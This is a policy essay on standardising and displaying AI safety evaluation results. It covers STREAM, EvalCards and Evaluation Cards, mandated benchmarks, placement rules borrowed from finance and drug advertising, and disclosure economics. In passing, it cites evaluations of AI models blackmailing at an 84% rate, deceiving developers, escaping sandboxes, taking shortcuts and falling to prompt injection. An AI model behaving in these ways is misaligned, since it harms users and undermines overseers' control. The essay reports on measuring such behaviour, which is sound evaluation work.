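The most detailed proposal for a common format is STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test bears on; scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
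| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who or what graded the answers; how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; confidence interval and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores and qualifications, or the reason for having none |
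| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusion about risk; evidence that would have overturned it; time for review before release; disagreements |

For each criterion, a report earns one point if it satisfies the criterion fully, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval with its confidence level, and a full point also requires the number of runs. Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to software graders, so no more than 23 apply to a single test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion.

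The standard requires all the information to be in one document. A developer that cites a public benchmark must include the human scores in its own report, even if they are in the original paper. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they share them with an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and the standard comes with a three-page template.

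An invented example in STREAM shows why the elicitation criteria matter. A model averages 47.3% on a biology test under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software to help it work through the tasks, and 63.7% when it also has more computing time and submits the best of five answers. Human experts average 62%. Depending on the testing conditions, a developer could truthfully report that the same model falls well short of experts or slightly exceeds them.

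Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predated the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, eight of them fully. Reporting on individual tests was much worse. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 for another, Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

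Applying the standard takes some judgement. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the reports independently. They then settled disagreements as a group and sent the scores to the companies for comment. A regulator could do the same, but it would need staff who understand biology tests.

STREAM would show readers whether two developers had met the six conditions, but it would not make developers meet them. It covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a badly flawed test can get a full score if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and human uplift trials, offering only preliminary guidance for them. Anthropic's bioweapons trial, which found a 2.53-fold uplift, therefore falls outside the standard, although it resembles a real threat more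 closely than any multiple-choice test does.

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Extending it to behavioural tendencies would take more rethinking. An expert's score helps readers interpret a virology result, but it isn't obvious what human baseline would help them interpret an 84% rate of blackmail.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other proposals have nearly identical names. One of them, EvalCards from Dhar and colleagues, is a short form that a developer fills in for each model. It grew out of a review of 68 papers on problems with evaluation reporting. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives capability and safety results in two separate tables with the same columns. It also has spaces below the tables for risk assessments by outsiders and footnotes.

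The filled-in sample EvalCard for OLMo 2, a small open model, has nine capability results and one safety result, a score of 80.6 with no metric. The sample for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Qwen model, has 11 capability results and no safety results. Neither card lists an outside risk assessment. A conventional model card can leave out safety tests without most readers noticing, but the omission is easier to see on an EvalCard because the empty safety table is directly below the full capability table.

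Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a procedure for challenging its claims, and want cards for the most capable models to include the evaluations that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires. But to keep the burden on developers low, the form doesn't require them to run any particular test. The safety table has columns for the benchmark, metric and prompting style, but none for attempts, safeguards or margin of error. In the prompt-injection example, one developer could enter 5% and the other 40%, and readers wouldn't know why the figures differed unless the developers explained it under "metric" or in a footnote.

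Evaluation Cards are more ambitious. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a public tool that gathers existing results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, matches up the different names for the same model or benchmark, and displays four signals about each result:

- whether the record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test;
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is;
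- who reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries;
- whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge by more than 5%, and which settings differed.

The tool doesn't give grades or set pass marks. It has one view for researchers and a plainer one for policymakers, which shows a missing setting as a sentence stating that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

Reuel and colleagues also used the tool to audit about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. The missing settings were usually the limit on the length of a model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Every record of an AI agent test lacked the plan and the limits for the run. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks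 for.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both developers and outsiders had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained about 17% of them. Some of this difference may reflect how the tool collects data, because a setting could count as missing if a developer described it in a PDF but nobody entered it in the database.

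The audit also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so one report could rarely be checked against another. Among the pairs with several reporters, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. In a narrower group of 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (52%) had scores that differed by that much. Some of these disagreements could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sample size. Still, if outsiders often get a different score on a test with the same name, readers have reason to doubt small gaps between companies that each tested only their own model.

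In the audit, results that came only from the developer were less common for safety benchmarks than for general or agent benchmarks. But the audit covers named benchmarks that many people can run. Nobody else can report results for a company's private blackmail scenario or bioweapons trial, because nobody else has the materials.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
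| STREAM | Missing details about how a developer ran and interpreted a chemical or biological benchmark | The developer's choice of test; uplift trials; other kinds of risk |
| EvalCards | Scattered results, and gaps that readers don't notice | Attempts, safeguards and margins of error; whether the developer ran any safety tests |
| Evaluation Cards | Missing settings and disagreements between reporters | Results with only one reporter; private tests |

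A law that adopted any of these would improve on SB 53, which lets developers choose their own format. STREAM would most help readers compare dangerous capabilities, because its criteria cover four of the six conditions (elicitation, safeguards, scoring and uncertainty). The other two conditions, measuring the same property and using the same tasks, require developers to run a common test.

### Whether a law has tests to name

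Common tests exist for some risks and hardly at all for others. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed them in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The conclusions are his own, not the Commission's. He calls cybersecurity "quite mature" and cites a set of tests from Meta that covers hacking ability and vulnerability to prompt injection. He found several efforts under way for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

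For general misuse, the best candidate in the review is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps some prompts private to make cheating harder. Many models failed on more than 10% of prompts, so at the time of the review the scores could still show differences between models. AILuminate doesn't measure whether an agent will break out of a sandbox or deceive its developer.

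Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety evaluations, but many of them cover very narrow questions, and many contain items written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He found that the field lacked common standards and open frameworks, and that each leading developer worked on its own.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described their elicitation methods in the documents that the Future of Life Institute examined, but the methods differed, and OpenAI didn't specify which tests used some of the techniques it listed. The institute's entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". A law could fairly quickly require those five to disclose something about their methods, but getting all eight developers to use the same protocol would take longer.

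Developers also test different properties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic focused on biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk. Readers would therefore have had no result for comparing that model with a rival on help with chemical weapons.

Two companies that test the same property may still score it by their own policies. In a system card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI checks whether the model's answers break "the relevant OpenAI policy". A developer with a stricter policy could report a higher failure rate for identical answers. A common test would therefore need a common definition of a harmful answer, and companies and governments disagree about that more than about whether a virology answer is correct.

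### Whether a law should name them

The argument for mandating specific tests is that a common reporting format, even one that requires developers to describe their tests fully, still lets them choose tests on which their models do well. If the law names the tests, developers lose that choice and must all publish results for the same tasks, and a company with a good result can advertise it. Shared tests could also save money. Vanschoren considers the cost of extensive safety testing a significant barrier and proposes shared infrastructure, with the expensive tests reserved for models that pass an initial capability threshold.

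The main objection is that fixed tests become less informative over time. Once nearly every model passes a test for refusing harmful requests, or correctly answers the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can no longer show which models are safer. OpenAI explained in the August card that its earlier standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", so it had introduced harder ones drawn from difficult real conversations. A statute that named the earlier tests would now require OpenAI to publish figures it no longer finds informative.

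OpenAI's replacement wouldn't make a good common test either. OpenAI built it around cases that its own existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The test would probably make a rival's model with different weaknesses look safer than it is. A fair common test has to draw its hard cases from many companies' models.

Some safety tests largely track general capability. A model that knows more biology will tend to score higher on a virology test, whatever its developer has done about safety. If the mandated table consisted of such tests, it would largely rank models in reverse order of capability. One of Vanschoren's examples has this problem. Under loss of control, he lists the "time horizon" devised by the research group METR, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. A longer horizon may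 well mean that a loss of control would do more damage, but it doesn't show whether the model would resist being controlled.

A single safety test could mislead, which is more a reason to choose tests in pairs than to have none. A virology test with the safeguards off measures how much a model could help someone cause harm, and a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the released product. A highly capable model with strong protections may be safer for the public than a weaker model with none.

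Supporters of mandated tests can address the problem of tests becoming outdated by having the law name a standards body instead of a specific test. Vanschoren proposes that groups of experts from several disciplines develop and validate benchmarks, update them every six months, and replace old methods when better ones appear. Such a body could supply the standardised protocols that Article 55 requires but doesn't name, and New York's new office could try to adopt them through its rule-making power.

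Frequent updates to a test would make scores harder to compare. If one company launches in June under the old edition and a rival launches in July under the new one, their scores aren't comparable. The body could run several existing models on both editions to show how much harder the new one was. Six months is also a long time in this market. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within 2026, so a body that needed several months to agree on new questions would always be testing for the abilities of older models. It would also have to keep many of its questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

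Outside testers already do some of this work. SecureBio ran four of its fixed question sets on an unreleased model and stated which version it tested and how much reasoning it allowed. If one evaluator did the same for every major developer, the results would meet most of the six conditions, and no legislature would have to choose the questions. The evaluator would need early access to each company's models, which SB 53 doesn't guarantee.

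A standards body could reasonably start with cybersecurity and resistance to harmful requests, where usable tests exist, and add biology as outside evaluators gain access. For deception and loss of control, any test written into law today would probably be poor. A more modest rule would suit those risks better, requiring each developer to publish its previous model's result on the same test next to the new one. Signatories of the EU Code already compare versions in their confidential reports, and the drop in Anthropic's result from 39% to 3.1% shows that the comparison can be informative. Customers still couldn't tell which company had the safest model, but they could see whether a company's models were getting better or worse. A developer that replaced its test would also have to run the new test on the old model, because otherwise it could avoid an unfavourable comparison by switching tests.

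## Whether readers notice and use mandated disclosures

Even if two safety results are fully comparable, customers might never see either of them. A result is available if anyone who looks for it can get it. Its prominence is how visibly the developer places it, so a figure is much more prominent in the headline of a launch announcement than on page 93 of a PDF. Its salience is how much readers notice it and use it in a decision. A law can require a developer to make a result available and prominent, but it can't require readers to notice or use it.

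### Public documents that few people read

The US Food and Drug Administration publishes the reviews behind its drug approvals, which always include the main trial data on benefits and harms. But Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, call these reviews "practically inaccessible" because they typically run to hundreds of pages, are poorly organised and have weak summaries. Consumers mostly see advertisements instead, and only 13% of the drug advertisements that Schwartz and Woloshin examined in popular magazines gave any data on how well the drug worked. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, describe much the same problem. They argue that regulators need to make the information more visible and easier to understand, as well as publish it.

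System cards are similar. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reports "clearly and conspicuously", but it still lets them put the safety results near the back of a long document.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores, suggests how much placement matters. The researchers worked with the City of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which began showing the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. The study found that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those for higher-scoring ones. When the researchers added an alert that appeared only for the low scorers, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert used the same cut-off as before, so it gave readers little new information. Most of the further drop probably came from making the bad score harder to miss.

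### Rules on placement in finance and drug advertising

Some laws do regulate placement. American companies must calculate their profits under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also publish their own measures, such as "adjusted EBITDA", which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and other costs the company chooses to exclude. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation requires a company that presents such a measure to present the most directly comparable GAAP measure "with equal or greater prominence". The regulation covers earnings releases as well as formal filings, according to Deloitte's *Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence*. An earnings release is the closest thing in finance to a launch announcement, because a company writes it for reporters and investors and publishes it on the day of the news.

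According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the SEC adopted this requirement with almost no debate, and its staff at first gave little guidance on what it meant. Under more concrete staff guidance from the SEC (2022), a company gives its own measure too much prominence if, for example, it presents that measure before the GAAP one or leaves the GAAP measure out of a headline that includes its own.

SEC staff enforce this partly by writing to companies. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a comment telling a company that had discussed adjusted EBITDA before its net loss to discuss the GAAP results first. This kind of enforcement takes little work, since an official can check the order of two figures without investigating whether it misled anyone. But the legal basis for insisting on that order is weaker than the comment suggests. An article on the legal site JD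 Supra points out that the regulation requires equal prominence but doesn't specifically require GAAP figures to come first, and that the SEC itself doesn't regard its staff's interpretations as rules.

Drug advertising has a looser requirement, "fair balance" between benefits and risks. According to slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2019), an advertisement may be misleading if its safety information isn't "reasonably comparable" in prominence and readability to its claims of effectiveness. The advertiser can keep the safety information concise if it prominently refers readers to a fuller discussion elsewhere in the advertisement. In 2023 the FDA added five standards to ensure that television and radio advertisements present the major risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". These standards don't change what the advertiser has to disclose.

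An advertiser can follow rules like these and still leave readers poorly informed. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a print advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe for depression. It lists akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among milder side effects such as headache and nausea. In the trials behind the drug's approval for depression, 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo. The advertisement legally omits those figures and any data on how well the drug works. A developer could similarly fill half of its launch page with general warnings about AI, so a rule on prominence also needs to specify what the disclosure must contain.

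### An equal-prominence rule for a launch announcement

A law requiring equal prominence in launch announcements would be hard to model on the accounting rule. Adjusted EBITDA and net loss are both amounts of money for the same company over the same period, so it is fairly obvious that they belong together. If an announcement opened with a table of coding scores, no safety result would correspond to those scores in this way. The drug advertising rule would be easier to copy because it requires balance across the whole advertisement, but the law would have to list the safety results that count.

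The rule could apply to any announcement that makes claims about what a model can do, much as the FDA requires balance in communications that make claims about a drug. The table shows what the rule might have required of Anthropic when it launched Claude 4.

| Part of the announcement | What Anthropic published | What the rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The claim that Claude Opus 4 is the world's best coding model | A sentence stating that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter protections against bioweapons misuse |
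| Scores in the text | 72.5% on SWE-bench and 43.2% on Terminal-bench | An uplift of 2.53 in the bioweapons trial, with the company's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 |
| Chart | A comparison with rivals' capability scores | A chart of similar size on safety, such as prompt-injection scores of 89% for Opus 4 and 88% for its predecessor |
| Appendix on method | The number of coding problems behind each company's score | The model version, safeguards, number of attempts and margin of error for each safety result |

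All of the added figures were already in the system card, so the rule would have made Anthropic's announcement somewhat longer and less appealing as marketing but required almost no extra testing. If Anthropic could have chosen which results to add, it might have picked the 65% reduction in shortcuts, which the announcement already used as a selling point. The law would therefore have to name categories, for example one result each for dangerous capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. It would also need to cover short posts on social media, where one sentence and a prominent link might be enough. Otherwise a developer could move its coding table to a post that the rule didn't cover.

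Companies and the SEC can also rely on investors knowing roughly what a net loss is. But most readers of a launch announcement don't know whether an uplift of 2.53 is good or bad, so the table includes the thresholds. Even with the thresholds, the figure would mean much less to a typical customer than the coding score beside it.

### Restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that a simple format can change behaviour comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to introduce grade cards. A restaurant got an A for an inspection score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. Where the cards were mandatory, restaurants had to display them in clear view of customers.

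In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie matched inspection results to sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors visited at random times, and cities within the county made displaying grade cards mandatory on different dates, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had cards with those that didn't yet have them. They also adjusted for two changes in the scoring rules.

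Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't respond to changes in their hygiene scores. After display became mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, but fell by 1% at C-grade ones. Restaurants therefore had a reason to clean up, and average inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. County inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners now saw the result at the door.

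Scores also rose by 3.25 points where restaurants could choose whether to display the card, about three quarters of the rise where display was mandatory. Jin and Leslie warn against relying on this comparison, because restaurants in those cities may have expected display to become mandatory soon. It is therefore weak evidence that a standard format achieves most of the benefit without compulsion.

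Their most famous result was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had accepted the result too, until they tried to plan their own trial. They then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before grading began, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak ended.

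Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. They found almost the same "effect" there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

In their published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They concede that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that grading may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such a spillover and found no significant sign of one, so the illness result now looks doubtful. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

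The surviving findings are encouraging for AI, since they show customers responding to a grade and firms responding to customers. But researchers struggled to measure the effect on harm, even though California had 910 of these hospital admissions in 1999 alone. AI catastrophes are so rare that researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a disclosure law had prevented one. They would have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether developers strengthened their safeguards.

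A grade can also become less useful as firms improve, because people can't use it to compare firms that share the top grade. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58% of Los Angeles restaurants had an A when the programme began, and 83% had one by 2003.

### Trials of the drug facts box

Grade cards reduce an inspection to one letter, which would be hard to justify for an AI model with several unrelated risks. The drug facts box is a closer match for AI safety results. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School designed it as a one-page table that shows how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug.

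They tested the box in two national randomised trials, which Wiencke describes in the school's magazine in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In one trial, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with facts boxes, and a control group of 122 saw them with the standard list of risks. In the facts-box group, 70% correctly identified the better drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the control group. In the other trial, on two heart drugs, 72% of the facts-box group correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

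The people with boxes also had numbers that the standard advertisements left out, so these large differences don't show that a table works better than prose. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of format by giving 2,305 UK residents the same information either as a table or as text. Half read about antibiotics for ear infections and half about flu vaccines, and all answered 12 questions. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, so the average person with the table did better than about 65% of people with the text. Six weeks later, the table's advantage in recall was only 0.12 standard deviations.

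The two groups did not differ in whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative. Brick and colleagues had predicted this because they chose treatments with no clear best option. People can understand a choice better without changing their minds. When the information does favour one side, displaying it prominently may affect the decision. Wang and colleagues cite a study of mock drug advertisements that prominently featured figures on severe side effects. People who saw them were less likely to consider taking the drug or to ask a doctor about it. But this was a survey, and people don't always do what they say they will.

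Together, the trials suggest that including the right numbers matters more than arranging them neatly. Putting a developer's general statements about "extensive testing" into a table would achieve little, but a table with the actual results, the previous model's results and the developer's thresholds would probably help much more.

### A label with little effect

Better-designed labels don't always change behavior. After Target redesigned the labels on its prescription bottles, researchers found that its customers were no more likely to take their medicines as prescribed than people who used other pharmacies (American Medical News, 2009). One plausible reason is that many people skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which a clearer label doesn't address. Similarly, a table of safety results wouldn't change the choices of customers who already know that a model is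 riskier and choose it because it is cheaper or writes better code.

Readers also find some kinds of information difficult even in a standard format. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews research on the Drug Facts Label, which is compulsory on medicines sold without a prescription. It describes the label's format as consistent and comprehensible, but concludes that the label communicates poorly when readers have to combine several pieces of information. To judge an AI model's risk of misuse, readers likewise have to combine its dangerous-capability and safeguard results.

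### The dispute over mandated disclosure

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is the most influential account of when disclosure works. They favour "targeted transparency", and their model is restaurant grading because, as Ho and colleagues summarise it, the information is simple and relevant when people are making a decision. They argue that disclosure succeeds when it becomes part of the routines of both users and disclosing firms. Users have to value the information, understand it and act on it while they can still choose. The firm then has to notice the change in their behaviour and respond by reducing the risk. If any of these steps fails, disclosure has little effect.

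The Los Angeles revenue data fit this account well. Diners saw the hygiene grade card before they sat down, and restaurants could see their revenue change. System cards currently fit it badly, because customers compare models using pages that list price and capability, and few of them open the PDF. Prominent placement would let customers see the information before they choose a model, but it wouldn't make them value it.

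The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure altogether. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In a law-review article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that lawmakers pass disclosure mandates for political reasons, that the firms that carry them out have poor incentives, and, most importantly, that people have trouble using what they receive. They add that the mandates can hurt the people they are meant to help. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then consider what kind would help.

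This last point is a serious challenge to SB 53. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it seems odd to tell customers about it instead of requiring better safeguards. SB 53 can be defended as a way for governments to gather evidence for later laws, but that defence gives no reason to expect customers to change their behaviour.

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly accept that many disclosures fail but find the pair's conclusion too sweeping. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, treats the best design for disclosure as unsettled. According to Ho and colleagues, even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the Los Angeles grade cards as an effective "emblem of simplification", although they later doubted the fall in illness.

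The evidence supports a position between these two. People can understand a few well-chosen numbers, and they sometimes act on a simple warning that concerns them directly. But a simple format doesn't guarantee a large response. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better homes, but that the effect was "minimal". A 200-page system card is much closer to the long documents that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise than to a letter grade in a window.

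### Who could act on a safety figure

Individual consumers are the readers most free to choose between models, but they have the least time to read disclosures. They could sensibly use a few safety results, such as how often a model lies or how well it resists prompt injection when it operates their browser, because these failures could mislead them or cost them money. A bioweapons result gives them much less practical guidance, because it concerns a use they have no plans for.

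An experiment could test how much safety results change readers' choice of model. Researchers could show participants launch pages for two models, include a safety table on both pages for a random half of participants, and ask which model they would use for a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share choosing the less safe model, they would need about 1,560 people in each group. They should let participants use the model they choose, because stated intentions may overstate the effect.

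Business buyers are better placed to act. A company that gives an AI agent access to customer records has a lot to lose from prompt injection, and it can require a minimum score before it buys. It may also have staff who can read a system card, so it needs detailed, comparable results more than it needs them to be prominent in the announcement. Insurers that pay for prescription drugs have a similar role. Wang and colleagues explain that these insurers decide which drugs to cover and need evidence comparing one drug with its alternatives. A large company choosing a model for thousands of employees also makes one decision for many users, so a few such buyers could give a developer more reason to improve than many individual customers could.

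Journalists influence what other people notice about a model launch, and they often have only a few hours to write about it. Wang and colleagues describe how the maker of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, announced that the drug slowed decline by 27%. The press release gave the underlying difference as 0.45 points but didn't mention that the scale has 18 points. News coverage repeated the company's framing, although 12.6% of patients had brain swelling. If technology reporters work in the same way, a safety table in a launch announcement would reach many people who never visit the developer's website. Reporters might still lead with the coding score, but they would at least have the safety results.

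Investors care about a safety result if it predicts costs, such as lawsuits, fines or a delayed release. A result close to a company's own danger threshold could matter to them because crossing the threshold might require expensive safeguards. The effect on share prices would be difficult to see because developers usually publish capability and safety results on the same day, so nobody can tell which of them moved the price. Occasionally a model card comes out later, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and researchers could check how Alphabet's shares moved that day. A single date would prove little, however, because the shares move every day for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

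Liability insurers could use safety results to set prices, charging less to cover a model with stronger safeguards. They have good reason to read the whole card, so it would hardly matter to them how prominently a result was displayed. But they need to know how a test score relates to later claims. They could learn this fairly quickly for common failures such as leaked customer data. For catastrophes they have no comparable history, and one event could cost more than an insurer could pay, so they might exclude the risk from their policies instead of pricing it.

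Regulators also don't need a figure to be prominent, because reading these reports is part of their job. A standard table would still help a small staff decide which models to examine first. The EU's AI Office can then order changes, which no customer can do.

### Risks to people who did not choose the model

The clearest difference between restaurant grades and AI safety disclosures is who is at risk. A diner can avoid getting ill from the food at a C-graded restaurant by not eating there, but someone who avoids a dangerous AI model can still be harmed by what other people do with it.

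Suppose that a less safe model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an incident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. With a world population of about 8 billion, the added risk to a randomly chosen person is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{8{,}000{,}000}$$

One person can't remove even this small risk by switching to a rival, because the model stays on the market. A purely self-interested customer would therefore choose the riskier model if it were slightly cheaper. Some customers would switch on principle, as some people pay more for fair-trade coffee, but we can't estimate how many from the Los Angeles revenue figures, because diners there were protecting themselves.

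The catastrophic risks SB 53 covers give individual customers little selfish reason to change models. If legislators want disclosure to work through customers' choices, they should also require results on dishonesty, sycophancy and everyday prompt injection, which affect customers' own interests. This could get readers used to looking at safety tables, but it wouldn't by itself give developers a commercial reason to reduce catastrophic risk.

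Some AI customers, such as security companies, may see a dangerous capability like hacking as an advantage, whereas diners agree that a clean kitchen is better. A prominent table of evaluation results could therefore help sell the riskier model unless it clearly separated what the model can do from how well the developer prevents misuse.

People who don't buy the model can still respond politically. Los Angeles supervisors voted for restaurant grade cards a month after a television report aired, before diners had any cards to use. A bad safety result in a launch announcement could similarly give reporters and legislators something specific to object to, even if every existing customer kept using the model.

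## Whether published safety results can be relied on

A prominent safety result misleads people if the developer chose an easy test, and a developer that never ran the test has no result to display. A duty to publish may encourage developers to choose easy tests or skip testing, because it makes a bad result more damaging to the developer that finds it.

### Why developers can stay silent

In theory, companies should disclose their results without a law. Suppose four developers each measure their own model's risk on a scale where 1 is safest, and get 1, 2, 3 and 4. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model has the average risk of 2.5, so the developers with a 1 and a 2 gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that the other two models average 3.5, so the developer with a 3 publishes too, and everyone can infer that the last one has a 4. Economists call this unraveling,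 and the standard account is a 1981 model by Sanford Grossman.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that the process can stop halfway. Grossman assumed that every firm knows the quality of its own product. If some firms have never tested theirs, customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or has no result. If the example also includes four untested developers with an average risk of 2.5, six developers are still silent after those with risks of 1 and 2 publish, and the average risk of those six is about 2.8. The developers with risks of 3 and 4 then look safer if they stay silent.

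Customers know that the large AI developers test their models, but not always which tests they ran. Anthropic, for instance, ran no evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a system card gives no result for a risk, the developer may therefore have left out a bad result or may not have tested for that risk.

Unraveling also requires customers to draw conclusions when a firm discloses nothing. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum find that firms have less reason to disclose voluntarily if even a small fraction of customers always assume that a product is safe. That fraction is probably large among people choosing a chatbot, since someone who never opens a system card can't notice what is missing from it.

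### How forced publication can discourage testing

A law can stop firms from withholding safety results by requiring them to publish whatever they find, but Polinsky and Shavell show that such a requirement gives firms less reason to investigate.

Suppose that a safety test costs a developer 1, in millions of dollars. It has a 70% chance of a good result, which would bring in 2 in extra sales, and a 30% chance of a bad result, which would cost 10 if it became public. A developer with the right to stay silent publishes the good result and buries the bad one, so the test is worth

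$$0.7\times 2+0.3\times 0-1=+0.4$$

If the developer must publish either result, the test is worth

$$0.7\times 2-0.3\times 10-1=-2.6$$

A developer that cared only about these sums would run the test if disclosure were voluntary and skip it if disclosure were mandatory. Under the mandate, the public would therefore learn nothing, instead of having a 70% chance of hearing good news.

The calculation assumes that a developer loses nothing by staying silent. If customers penalize silence by an amount *s*, a developer under the voluntary rule loses *s* whether it hides a bad result or hasn't tested. The test is then worth 0.4 + 0.7*s*, because it offers a 70% chance of avoiding the penalty. Under a mandate, customers can infer that a silent developer hasn't tested. If they penalize it for that, the developer will test once the penalty exceeds 2.6. Customers may have good reason to penalize it,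 because developers that expect bad results are the most likely to avoid testing.

The example is also less favorable to testing than Polinsky and Shavell's model. Their customers start with a correct view of the average risk, and a firm can adjust its price to what it learns, so a test always has some value before its cost, even under a mandate. In the example, the test is worth −1.6 before its cost. That could happen if customers had been too optimistic, or if a bad result also delayed the launch or forced the developer to add expensive safeguards. Both seem realistic for AI. In the original model, a mandate still reduces testing, but either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which one is.

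Developers have other reasons to test, the main one being that they can fix what they find. Suppose that repairing and retesting a model costs 3 and always leads to a good result, and that the developer has to publish only the final result. The test is then worth

$$0.7\times 2+0.3\times(2-3)-1=+0.1$$

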